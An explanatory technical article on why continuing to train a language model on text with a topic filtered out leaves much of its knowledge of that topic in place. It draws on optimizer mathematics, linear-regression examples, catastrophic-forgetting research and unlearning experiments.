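# Why training on text lacking a topic erases little of a language model's prior knowledge of it

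## What does it mean to train a model further on text that lacks a topic?

A large language model is a neural network trained on text, and most of its knowledge of a subject comes from documents on that subject in its training data. Developers who want a model without that knowledge can remove the documents before training begins. If the model is already trained, they might try to avoid training a new one by continuing to train it on text that leaves the subject out, expecting the old knowledge to fade from disuse. Much of it usually stays because of how training changes the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned.

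### Next-token training

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows in the document. The usual measure of the mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, an average over the positions in a batch of text:

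$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_w(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $w$ denotes the weights, $x_i$ the token at position $i$, and $N$ the number of positions. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. The loss at a position is 0.69 nats if the model gives the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 nats if it gives it one in a hundred. Only tokens in the batch enter the sum, so the model's predictions on other text do not affect the loss.

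The gradient $g$ gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. It points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The simplest rule is $w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta g_t$, where the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. For scale, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on batches of about 4.2 million tokens, so the first 500 billion tokens took 119,209 steps.

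Most developers of large models use a more elaborate rule called AdamW. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proposed it, and according to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) it has become the default in many deep learning frameworks. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and then moves the weight:

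$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t$$

$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$w_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The rest of the formula considerably affects what happens to old knowledge.

Old gradients soon lose their influence on the running mean $m$. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the value O'Brien and colleagues used, a gradient that occurs once has lost 99 per cent of its influence 44 steps later. Dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ normalises the step, so a weight whose gradients are tiny but always point the same way moves by about $\eta$ each time, just as a weight with large, steady gradients does. When a weight's gradients flip sign at random, they mostly cancel in the mean, but for independent random gradients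 and $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the typical step is still a little under a quarter of $\eta$.

The remaining factor, $1-\eta\lambda$, applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, whatever the data. Earlier software usually got a similar effect by adding a penalty for large weights to the loss. Loshchilov and Hutter showed that Adam's normalising division also scales the gradient of this penalty, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others. They therefore modified Adam to create AdamW, which applies the decay separately from the gradient.

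The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the convention. In the original paper, a schedule multiplier scales the decay, but the base learning rate does not. The widely used PyTorch library also multiplies the decay by the learning rate. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) analyses this form, and the formula above follows it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical $\lambda$ for language models, and O'Brien and colleagues list the same value with a peak learning rate of 0.0003. Under the PyTorch convention, those settings remove 0.003 per cent of each weight per step. Under the original convention, with the multiplier at 1, they would remove 10 per cent, which is clearly not intended.

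### Three ways to change what a model has read

Call the unwanted subject the target topic, and call training text from which someone has removed the documents about it filtered text.

Filtering from scratch means training a model from random weights on filtered text only. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology relevant to biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list of 6,178, which was 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. They then made slightly more than one pass through the remaining documents, so that the filtered models were trained on as many tokens (550 billion) as the unfiltered one. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used the same procedure for text about AI systems, to test whether training on a lot of text about misbehaving AI makes a model more likely to misbehave.

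Filtered continuation starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights at some point in training, after the model has learned the target topic. The model then goes through continued pretraining, which is further next-token training on ordinary documents, in this case ones that contain nothing on the topic. The loss and the update rule stay the same. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025), which restarts checkpoints on edited batches, also restores the optimizer's two running averages. The learning rate $\eta$ has to be chosen again, because most schedules bring it close to zero by the end of training. It multiplies both the gradient step and the weight decay, so this choice affects how fast the weights change.

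Filtered continuation has little in common with machine unlearning because it never shows the model the topic. Circuit breaking, an unlearning-like safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering, uses documents on the dangerous topic to train the model to scramble its internal response to them.

Document insertion, by contrast, is continued pretraining on text with added documents about the target topic. In one variant, Tice and colleagues trained finished base models on a further billion tokens. Half of these came from synthetic documents about how AI systems behave, and half were replay, meaning samples of the earlier training text.

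### Why anyone wants a substitute for filtering from scratch

Training a model from scratch on text filtered to remove a topic shows directly what the model would be like had it never read about that topic. This is very expensive, mainly because of the training itself. Even the most thorough version of the filter in *Deep Ignorance* added only 0.83 per cent to the computation. Tice and colleagues put one run of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards, at about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor. O'Brien and colleagues report 15,632 GPU-hours for a run of the same size, or about five days on 128 processors, and they paid for their pretraining runs with a compute contract of $476,000.

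Each new topic requires another training run, and so does each change to the filter. Repeating a run with a different random seed costs just as much. Tice and colleagues could not afford to do so, so they cannot tell how much of a small difference between two of their models is due to chance. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) observe in *Train Once, Answer All* that the insight from one research project often does not justify training a general-purpose model from scratch, so they conducted ten experiments in a single run.

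Continuing from a checkpoint would take far less compute than a full run. One billion tokens is 1/550 of the training text in these runs, so if compute grows in proportion to tokens, training on that many takes about 36 GPU-hours, compared with 20,000 for a full run. If five billion tokens per topic were enough, a researcher could test a hundred topics with roughly the compute of one full run.

Safety is another motive. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on 300 million tokens of the removed material. A company with a finished model would like to give it the same resistance without starting again. These benefits depend on whether further training on filtered text produces a model close to one trained on filtered text from the start.

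### Why should a withheld topic survive?

Training a language model further on text that lacks a topic erases little of what it knows about that topic, although early experiments on small neural networks suggest that billions of tokens of unrelated text should erase it completely. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) traces the discovery of such forgetting to McCloskey and Cohen, who in 1989 taught a small network the 17 sums that involve adding one until it knew them perfectly, then taught it the 17 sums that involve adding two. Within one to five passes through the new sums, the share of correct answers on the old ones fell from 100 to 20 per cent. After five more passes it was 1 per cent, and by the fifteenth pass the network answered none of the old sums correctly.

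McCloskey and Cohen also ran a version of a memory experiment in which people learn to pair a nonsense syllable with an adjective ("dax" with "regal", say) and then learn to pair the same syllable with a different adjective. When they tested their network on the first list, it tended to produce something like the answer from the second, so the old association had been replaced more than it had faded. The sums conflict less directly, since 2 + 3 = 5 does not contradict 1 + 3 = 4. But the two problems share a term, so the second task repeatedly trained the network to give a different answer to nearly the same input, and it contained nothing else.

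Filtered text supplies no such rival answer, because a page about cookery or contract law does not answer questions on virology at all. The old experiments therefore show how fast training can overwrite knowledge when the new data require different outputs for similar inputs. They provide much less evidence about what happens to knowledge of topics missing from the new data.

The experiments that showed catastrophic interference also used networks that knew nothing else. French reports that when McRae and Hetherington first trained a network on random samples from a domain with a lot of regular structure, catastrophic interference disappeared from its later learning. French attributes this to new examples from such a domain resembling what the network has already learned, so that they disturb it little. A language model at the end of pretraining is surely closer to that case than to a network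 trained only on 17 sums.

Old knowledge can still fade in three ways. Interference is damage done when new training changes weights that the old knowledge also depends on. Drift is gradual movement of the weights in no consistent direction, which builds up because each update is based on only a sample of the text and so carries some noise. Weight decay keeps shrinking weights even where the filtered text provides no gradient to build them back up.

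### What "forgotten" can mean

How much a model has lost depends on the test, and the most obvious test is whether it still produces the knowledge when asked. Multiple-choice scores can overstate that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used a test of knowledge related to biological weapons, with four options per question. When they gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B the options without the questions, it still picked the right answer 54.67 per cent of the time. Their own model trained on strictly filtered data scored 39.91 per cent on the full test, against 52.79 per cent for the one trained on unfiltered data. A score well above the 25 per cent expected from blind guessing therefore doesn't prove that knowledge has survived, and the right comparison is with a model that never saw the topic.

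A model may also stop producing something that its internal representations, the patterns of activity between input and output, still hold. This is called suppression. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar, then continued training them on text that left out some of its rules. The models soon stopped generating sentences with the missing rules, but their internal representations of those rules stayed nearly intact for orders of magnitude more training steps.

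The remaining test is relearning, which means training the model on the lost material again and measuring how long it takes to recover. Psychologists call the time saved compared with the original training "savings", an idea that goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus's studies of memory. According to French, Hetherington and Seidenberg applied this test to networks that had forgotten everything by the ordinary test, and found that many of them recovered the old associations very quickly. Later work found cases of deeper forgetting. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) trained a deep network on one task after another while returning to the old ones, and the effort needed to restore performance on an old task fell roughly as a power law with each return.

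Quick relearning may not show that a model retained a topic, because a model that never saw the topic may also learn it quickly by drawing on related subjects. The comparison should again be with a model trained from scratch on filtered text, and for the biological material the difference is large. O'Brien and colleagues note that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo the safeguards that developers add to models that have already learned such material, while their filtered models withstood thousands of steps.

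## Why does gradient descent leave unused knowledge in place?

Linear regression is the simplest model in which knowledge survives further training on data that leave it out, and it is small enough to work through by hand. The model multiplies each number in an input $x$ by a weight and adds up the results, so its prediction is $x^\top w$. For a target $y$ and a loss of $\tfrac12(x^\top w-y)^2$, the gradient is

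$$g=(x^\top w-y)\,x$$

The term in brackets is the model's error, a single number, so the gradient is always a multiple of the input. Each step therefore moves the weights in the direction of some input in the training data, and the total change is a weighted sum of those inputs. If part of the weight vector is orthogonal (at right angles) to every input in the data, training leaves that part unchanged.

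Gradient descent can leave part of the starting weights unchanged whenever the training inputs do not cover every direction in which the weights could move. This is always the case in an overparameterised model, meaning here one with more weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the data perfectly, and which one gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. Two models can therefore train on the same filtered data, both reach zero loss, and still differ on the topic that the data omit.

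### A model with three weights

Let the input (1, 1, 0) stand for general text and (0, 1, 1) for text on the target topic. The right answer for both is 2. Only the general input uses the first weight, only the topic input uses the third, and both use the second. Training on the two examples together, with all weights starting at zero, gives the weights (2/3, 4/3, 2/3), which predict 2 for each input.

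If we now remove the topic example and continue training on the general one, the weights do not move, because the model already predicts 2 for the general example and so the error and gradient are both zero. The topic prediction stays at 2 however long training continues. If training instead starts from zero with only the general example, the weights end at (1, 1, 0). That model predicts 1 for the topic input, half the correct value, because both inputs use the second weight, which training on the general example raised from 0 to 1.

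The old weights split into two parts:

$$\left(\tfrac23,\tfrac43,\tfrac23\right)=(1,1,0)+\left(-\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac23\right)$$

The first part lies along the general input, (1, 1, 0), and equals the weights that training from zero on the general example produces. The second part is orthogonal to the general input, so it contributes nothing to the general prediction. It contributes exactly 1 to the topic prediction, which accounts for the whole difference between the two models. Gradient descent on the general example can move the weights only along (1, 1, 0), so it can never change the second part.

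### The general result

The same split works for any number of weights and examples. Let the columns of a matrix $X$ be the retained inputs. The projection $P=X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$ keeps the part of a vector that is a combination of those inputs and drops the rest. When gradient descent runs until it fits the data perfectly, it ends at the fitting weights closest to its starting point. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, used this property to analyse further training on retained data, which they call fine-tuning. Starting from old weights $w_{\text{old}}$, it ends at

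$$w_{\text{cont}}=(I-P)\,w_{\text{old}}+P\,w_{\text{fit}}$$

where $w_{\text{fit}}$ is any set of weights that answers every retained example correctly. Training from zero on the same data ends at $P\,w_{\text{fit}}$, since there is no old part to keep. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$w_{\text{cont}}-w_{\text{scratch}}=(I-P)\,w_{\text{old}}$$

The retained answers cancel out of the difference between the two models because both models learn the same things from the filtered data. Only the orthogonal part of the old weights remains in that difference.

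Ding and colleagues state two theorems about a model that first fits all the data perfectly and is then trained further on only the retained data. In both, its loss on the removed examples stays at zero. The theorems differ in the loss of a second model, trained on only the retained data with weights that start at zero. Theorem 1 covers the case in which the removed and retained examples share no features, so no weight is used for both. The second model's loss on the removed examples then equals their average squared target, as if it always predicted zero. Theorem 2 allows any number of shared features, as in the three-weight example. The second model can use these features to predict the removed examples, and its loss depends on how accurate those predictions are. In the example, it predicts 1 instead of 2, a squared error of 1.

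Both theorems hold because the old weights already fit the retained data. The nearest weights that fit it are therefore the old ones, and training never moves away from them. Ding and colleagues ran a simulation with 30 retained and 10 removed examples, and varied the number of retained examples used for further training from 1 to 29. The loss on the removed examples always stayed at zero, whether the two sets shared no features or eight.

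The projection formula describes only where training ends. Fraboni, Van Waerebeke and colleagues (2024), in *SIFU*, give a similar example that follows it step by step. Their subject is federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data, and they wanted to remove one participant's contribution afterwards. In the notation used here, $N$ steps of gradient descent from weights $w_0$ lead to

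$$w_N=(I-\eta XX^\top)^N w_0+\eta\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}(I-\eta XX^\top)^n X y$$

Only the first term contains the starting point. The matrix $I-\eta XX^\top$ scales each of its eigenvectors by the corresponding eigenvalue. With more features than examples, at least one eigenvalue is exactly 1, so repeated multiplication leaves the part of the starting point in that direction unchanged. Fraboni and colleagues conclude that no amount of further training on the remaining data can produce the model that retraining from a random start would.

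In the three-weight example with a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the starting point's influence along the general input by 0.8, so about 1 per cent of that influence remains after 20 steps. In the two directions orthogonal to the general input, all of the influence remains, however many steps training takes.

If the starting weights are the obstacle, changing them should help, and Ding and colleagues prove that it does. If someone sets to zero all the weights that only the removed examples use, then trains on the retained data, the resulting model has exactly the same losses as one trained from zero, provided the features are entirely separate. In the three-weight example, deleting the third weight leaves the general prediction at 2 and lowers the topic prediction from 2 to 4/3. The model trained from zero predicts 1 for the topic, so a third of the gap remains, because the topic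 had also enlarged the shared weight. Ding and colleagues treat such a remainder as negligible, which seems optimistic when features overlap this much. Also, nobody knows which weights in a real network are used by only one topic. The method they tested on images chooses weights by the size of their gradients on the retained images, then also trains on the removed images with wrong labels, so it is an active form of unlearning.

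### When the retained data do change the topic

So far the model has had nothing to learn from the retained example. Now suppose the right answer for the general input changes from 2 to 3. Training adds half of the general input to the old weights, which gives (7/6, 11/6, 2/3). The general prediction is now 3, and the topic prediction has moved from 2 to 2.5. This shift in the topic prediction is interference, and it happens because both inputs use the second weight, which training increased to fit the general input.

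Interference has made the model's answer on the topic wrong, but the model is no closer to one that never learned the topic. Training from zero with the new target gives (3/2, 3/2, 0), which predicts 1.5 for the topic input. The two models' predictions for this input still differ by exactly 1, as they did before the target changed. Both miss the right answer by 0.5, so they would score the same on a test that measured only the size of the error.

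A single step on the general example changes the topic prediction by

$$\Delta=-\eta\,(x_{\text{gen}}^\top w-y_{\text{gen}})\,(x_{\text{topic}}^\top x_{\text{gen}})$$

The first bracket is the error on the general example, and the second measures how much the two inputs overlap. Interference occurs only when both are nonzero, so there is none if the model already fits the general data or if the inputs are orthogonal.

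The order of learning matters for the same reason. Suppose the model starts from zero and learns the topic example first, then the general example with its original target of 2. After the first stage the weights are (0, 1, 1), which predict 1 for the general input. Correcting that error in the second stage moves the topic prediction from 2 to 2.5. With the same two examples, training on both together and then on the general example alone caused no damage. McCloskey and Cohen taught their network its two sets of sums one after the other, whereas a language model learns the target topic while it is also learning everything else.

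In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) analyze linear models that learn one task after another. They assume that a single set of weights could fit every task, so any forgetting results from the order alone. With two tasks, the model is certain to retain the first, whatever the target outputs are, only if every principal angle between the tasks is 0 or 90 degrees. These angles compare the directions covered by the two tasks' inputs. Forgetting after one pass through both tasks is worst at 45 degrees. Learning the second task mostly confirms what the model learned from the first when the two are nearly the same, and mostly leaves it unchanged when they are nearly orthogonal.

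Forgetting can be much worse over longer sequences of tasks. Evron and colleagues constructed sequences that make the model forget almost everything about the earlier tasks, even though one set of weights could fit them all. Forgetting shrinks towards zero if the same tasks keep recurring, in a cycle or at random, but training on filtered text never revisits the target topic. Linear theory therefore doesn't guarantee that old knowledge is safe. The protection it predicts is strongest when the model has already learned the retained material along with the topic, which is roughly the case for a language model that continues training on a filtered version of its own pretraining text.

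### An image classifier trained without one of its classes

Ding and colleagues also tested the idea on a real network. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for 182 passes through the data. They then removed one class from the data and trained the network on the rest for ten more passes. The learning rate was 0.01 for these passes, whereas the original training had started at 0.1. For comparison, they trained another network from scratch without that class.

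The main measure, unlearning accuracy, is the percentage of the removed images that the network gets wrong. The membership score comes from an attack that tries to detect from a network's outputs whether an image was in its training data. On both measures, a higher score means less trace of the removed images. All figures are percentages, averaged over five runs.

| Measure | Trained from scratch without the class | Trained further without the class |
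|---|---|---|
| Unlearning accuracy | 100.00 | 8.36 |
| Membership score on removed images | 100.00 | 40.76 |
| Accuracy on retained training images | 100.00 | 99.92 |
| Accuracy on test images | 94.81 | 94.41 |

After ten passes without any examples of the class, the network still labelled 91.64 per cent of the removed images correctly, even though the loss on every retained image favours a lower probability for the missing class. The network trained from scratch labelled none of them correctly, as expected, since it had never had a reason to use that label. The two networks perform almost identically on the retained images, so good performance there does not show how much information about the missing class a network still holds. The same experiment on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, left a gap of 87.96 points in unlearning accuracy.

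The gap is much smaller when the removed images come from all the classes at random. A network trained from scratch on the rest of CIFAR-10 gets 94.20 per cent of the removed images right, because it has learned from thousands of similar ones. The network trained further without the removed images gets 99.82 per cent right. Further training loses very little accuracy on the removed images in either experiment, but in this one the network would have had most of that accuracy without ever training on them. Similarly, the three-weight model reaches a prediction of 1 without the topic example.

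These conditions make it easy for the old knowledge to survive. The network classified almost every retained image correctly before the extra training began, so there was little left to correct, and the run was short, with ten passes at a low learning rate. Fraboni and colleagues allowed longer runs, giving each method 25, 33 or 50 per cent of the original training time. Plain further training still failed on the four image collections for which they used neural networks, because it did not forget enough.

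### Where a language model departs from the linear case

A language model never reaches zero loss. Several words can follow most phrases, so even an ideal model assigns the actual next token a probability below one, and every batch produces a gradient. In linear regression, a persistent gradient still doesn't move the part of the weights orthogonal to the general input, because noise in the target changes the length and sign of each step but every step stays parallel to that input. Suppose the target for the general input alternates between 1 and 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the general prediction settles into swinging between about 1.89 and 2.11, and the topic prediction swings half as far, between about 1.94 and 2.06.

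A more serious departure is that no single set of weights gives perfect answers to everything in the training text. Suppose that documents on the target topic make up a share $q$ of the text and that pretraining has reached the lowest joint loss. The gradients from the two kinds of text then cancel:

$$q\,g_{\text{topic}}+(1-q)\,g_{\text{gen}}=0$$

When one set of weights fits everything, as in the theorems, both gradients are zero and removing the topic documents makes no difference. Otherwise only their weighted sum is zero, so removing the topic documents leaves the gradient $g_{\text{gen}}=-\tfrac{q}{1-q}\,g_{\text{topic}}$. Training steps against this gradient, which moves the weights in the direction that raises the topic loss fastest. If $q$ is the share of documents that the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed, this gradient is about 9 per cent as strong as the topic's own.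 Filtered text can therefore erode knowledge of a topic wherever the weights were a compromise between the two kinds of text.

The erosion eventually stops. If nine in ten documents are general and give the answer 2 for some input, while the rest are topic documents and give 4 for the same input, joint training settles on the average, 2.2. Further training on only the general documents lowers the prediction to 2, which is also where training on them from scratch ends. So where the two kinds of text directly conflict, continuing training on filtered text has the same result as training on it from scratch. But it doesn't change what the topic documents taught in directions that the general documents never use.

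A language model may have fewer of these unused directions than the word "overparameterised" suggests. *Deep Ignorance* trained its models on about 80 tokens per weight. In linear regression, that many independent examples would cover every direction. There would then be only one best set of weights, and enough further training would reach it from any starting point.

However, the retained text can cover some directions much more weakly than others, and the step-by-step formula gives the rate at which the old weights shrink in each. If coverage of a direction is so weak that each step multiplies the old weights there by 0.999999, about 90 per cent of their value remains after 100,000 steps. How much survives then depends on the length of the run. Continuing training on one billion tokens, which takes roughly 240 steps at the batch size of *Deep Ignorance*, would leave the weights in such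 a direction almost unchanged.

Having far more weights than examples also makes overlap less likely. Goldfarb and Hand (2022), in *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks*, studied a linear model that learns one task and then a second whose inputs are those of the first after a random rotation or reflection. In a space with very many dimensions, this puts the two sets of inputs at nearly right angles. They proved that, with high probability, the loss that the second task adds on the first is at most

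$$\left(66\sqrt{\frac{n}{p}}+\frac{12}{p\gamma}\right)\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $p$ the number of weights, $\gamma$ the strength of the signal in the inputs, and $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ the loss of a model that always outputs zero. Even without the second term, the bound falls below $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ only when there are more than 4,356 weights per example. The bound is pessimistic, since in simulations with 100 examples, forgetting already declined as the number of weights grew towards 2,000. Still, language models have far fewer weights per example, and their topics are not random rotations of one another. Pages on virology and cookery, for example, share their grammar and most of their common words.

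Using Adam also weakens the guarantee. The linear argument holds only if each update is a combination of the inputs, but Adam's normalising division rescales each weight's update separately. Take a general input (2, 1, 0) and a topic input (1, −2, 0), which are orthogonal. Plain gradient descent on the general input never changes the prediction for the topic input. Adam moves the first two weights by equal amounts, so whenever the general prediction rises by 3, the topic prediction falls by 1. The third weight's gradient is always zero, so Adam leaves it unchanged, though AdamW's weight decay would shrink it.

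Adding layers weakens the argument further. In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022) compared a linear model with a two-layer linear network, which multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $U$ and then by a vector $v$ to predict $v^\top Ux$. The two models can represent the same functions. They prove (Claim 4.1) that for some pairs of tasks the linear model forgets nothing while the two-layer network can forget. In their proof, the inputs of the two tasks are orthogonal, so training on the second task leaves $Ux$ unchanged for every input $x$ from the first, for the same reason as before. But both tasks use $v$, and when training on the second task changes it, the predictions for the first task change too.

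The smallest two-layer example has one hidden unit. Let the topic input be (1, 0) and the general input (0, 1), with $U=(1,1)$ and $v=1$, so that both predictions are 1. Training on the general input with a target of 2 increases that input's weight in $U$ and the shared weight $v$ together until each is $\sqrt2$, which gives the required product of 2. The topic's weight in $U$ does not change, but the topic prediction rises from 1 to 1.41 because $v$ has grown. If the general target had stayed at 1, nothing would have changed, since the two-layer network also forgets only when there is an error to correct.

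In networks with several layers, orthogonal inputs are no longer enough, and the gradients have to be orthogonal instead. For a small step on general text, the change in the topic loss is approximately $-\eta\,g_{\text{topic}}^\top g_{\text{gen}}$. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that widening a network brought the angle between the gradients of successive image tasks closer to 90 degrees and reduced forgetting. In one test, they used five tasks of handwritten digits, each rotated a little further than the last. A network with 32 units per layer lost an average of 36.9 percentage points of accuracy on earlier tasks, compared with 26.7 points for one with 2,048. Making networks deeper did not help and sometimes made forgetting worse.

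The larger network still forgot a good deal, but each new rotation gave it images it did not yet classify well, so it had errors to correct. A language model that continues training on filtered text has already learned most of what it can from that text, so the useful part of the gradient is small. Its layers are still shared across subjects, though, and every document trains the same output layer.

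## Can text that never mentions a topic still push against it?

At every position in a training text, a language model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens of thousands of tokens. Training lowers the probability of every token except the correct one. A cookery page that never mentions viruses therefore makes the model slightly less likely to predict the word "virus". So filtered text provides a gradient against a missing topic, at least in the output layer. The effect on old knowledge depends on the optimizer and on how many of the topic's words disappear from the text.

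### What the softmax does to absent words

The output layer has one row of weights, $w_t$, for each token $t$. The rest of the network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden state. Each token's score is $z_t=h^\top w_t$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_t=\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the next token in the document is $y$, the loss at that position is

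$$L=-\ln p_y=-z_y+\ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the logarithm of the sum with respect to $z_t$ is $p_t$. The term $-z_y$ contributes −1 for the right token and nothing for the others. Multiplying by $h$, the derivative of the score with respect to the row, gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t}=(p_t-\mathbf 1[t=y])\,h$$

where $\mathbf 1[t=y]$ is 1 for the right token and 0 for every other. Training steps against this gradient, so it moves the right token's row towards $h$ and every other row away from it. Suppose the model gives "virus" a probability of one in a million at some point in a recipe, and gives the right word one half. Under plain gradient descent, the row for the right word then moves half a million times as far as the row for "virus".

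The step for "virus" changes its score in another context, with hidden state $h'$, by $-\eta\,p_t\,h^\top h'$. It therefore lowers the word's score on a page about virology only if the hidden states there have a positive dot product with those in the recipe. In the original training text, documents on virology raised the score again each time "virus" was the correct next word. Filtering removes most of these upward updates but leaves the downward ones. With plain gradient descent, the downward updates would hardly matter, and they would shrink further as the word's probability fell.

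The model turns each token it reads into a vector using a separate table, the input embeddings. A batch uses only the rows for the tokens it contains, so the loss gives every other row a gradient of exactly zero. Some models instead have tied embeddings, where one table serves for both input and output, so even the rows for absent tokens receive a gradient from the output layer.

### How Adam enlarges a faint push

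With Adam's normalising division, a gradient with a steady value $g$ moves a weight by a fraction $|g|/(|g|+\epsilon)$ of the learning rate. The usual value of $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$, which makes almost no difference unless the gradient is extremely small:

| Steady gradient | Fraction of a full step, $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ | Fraction of a full step, $\epsilon=10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 1.00 | 0.99 |
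| $10^{-4}$ | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.50 | 0.0001 |

So a steady gradient of one millionth moves a weight almost as far as one that is ten thousand times larger. Gradients on absent words are small but fairly steady, because the word never occurs to reverse them and hidden states in different contexts are partly alike.

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained from scratch. The softmax gradients sum to zero across the vocabulary, since the push towards the right token equals the combined push against all the others. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average row where it is. Under Adam, the running mean of a row's squared gradient is roughly proportional to how often its token occurs, so rare tokens take larger steps relative to their gradients, and the updates no longer cancel.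 In a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the average row ended up 82 per cent as long as a typical row, so the whole table had shifted in one direction. When all rows shared one squared-gradient value, the figure was 3 per cent.

### An experiment on where forgetting happens

Movement in the output layer does not necessarily damage old knowledge. To test whether it does, Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, continued training open models on 40 million tokens of Korean text without replay. They measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on English and code. They then repeated each run with one group of weights frozen at its original values, and counted the resulting drop in forgetting as that group's share of the total.

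They formed the groups by splitting the weights into the input embeddings, the output embeddings and the body of the network (all the layers in between), then dividing each of these into bands by $\sqrt{\hat v}$, Adam's measure of the typical size of a weight's gradient. The table gives the percentage of forgetting that freezing each group removed, with the change in how much Korean the model learned in brackets.

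| Model | Output embeddings, gradients below $10^{-6}$ | Body, gradients below $10^{-6}$ | Body, gradients from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 31.4 (+5.2) | 2.7 (+8.6) | 56.3 (−40.7) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.7 (+2.0) | −1.3 (+0.3) | 43.8 (−23.8) |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 37.0 (+0.1) | 0.2 (−0.5) | 57.0 (−13.5) |
| OLMo-2-1B | 31.3 (+1.6) | 0.7 (−0.3) | 25.5 (−1.0) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (tied) | 51.0 (+4.4) | 0.2 (0.0) | 26.8 (−36.3) |

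Freezing the output embedding weights with the smallest gradients removed between 31 and 51 per cent of the forgetting and did not reduce what the models learned. Weights with gradients this small make up about three quarters or more of the output embeddings but only around 1 per cent of the body, so the number of weights frozen might explain the result. To check this, Han and colleagues froze an equal number of body weights, starting with those with the smallest gradients, which removed only 0.4 to 12.3 per cent of the forgetting. Freezing the input embedding weights with the smallest gradients made almost no difference.

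These results don't fully support the paper's subtitle, which locates catastrophic forgetting in the output embeddings. In three of the five models, freezing the body weights with larger gradients removed more forgetting than freezing the output weights did. But it also prevented much of the learning, because the same weights store the new material. The shares of forgetting removed by freezing each group do not add up to 100 per cent, since freezing one group changes how the others develop. The experiment does show that a large part of the forgetting depends on output weights that are hardly needed to learn the new text.

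The groups are based on gradient size, which is only a proxy for token rarity. In a more direct test, Han and colleagues froze the output rows of all tokens that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the new text. This removed 38 to 71 per cent of the forgetting in the same five models. Training every row but raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output layer alone removed 41 to 70 per cent. Typical gradients in that layer are a few hundred-millionths, so the higher $\epsilon$ shrinks the step to less than a thousandth of its full size. Typical gradients in the model's body are hundreds of times larger. In seven of the full set of eight models, which had up to 12 billion parameters, raising $\epsilon$ removed 39 to 68 per cent of the forgetting, again without reducing what they learned on average.

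The eighth model, Pythia-160M, was unstable. At the learning rate Han and colleagues chose for it, $3\times10^{-4}$, its loss on the old text rose by 3.1 nats, and raising $\epsilon$ made that increase about 22 per cent larger. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the loss rose by only 0.49 nats, and raising $\epsilon$ removed 74 per cent of the increase. The failure seems to come from a learning rate high enough to damage the whole network rather than from the model's small size. Pythia-410M was also inconsistent. Over six runs that differed only in their random seed, raising $\epsilon$ reduced the loss increase by between 4.6 and 46.6 per cent.

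If the softmax push is responsible, the rows of absent tokens should all move in roughly the same direction, away from the average hidden state. In the three models trained on Korean, one direction accounted for 66 to 81 per cent of these rows' squared movement, compared with 3 to 13 per cent for frequent tokens. The shared direction only partly matched the predicted one. The cosine between them, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.40 in Qwen trained on Korean and 0.65 in Pythia-1.4B trained on mathematics. Both values are well above the roughly 0.03 or less expected by chance, but below the 0.7 that Han and colleagues had specified in advance.

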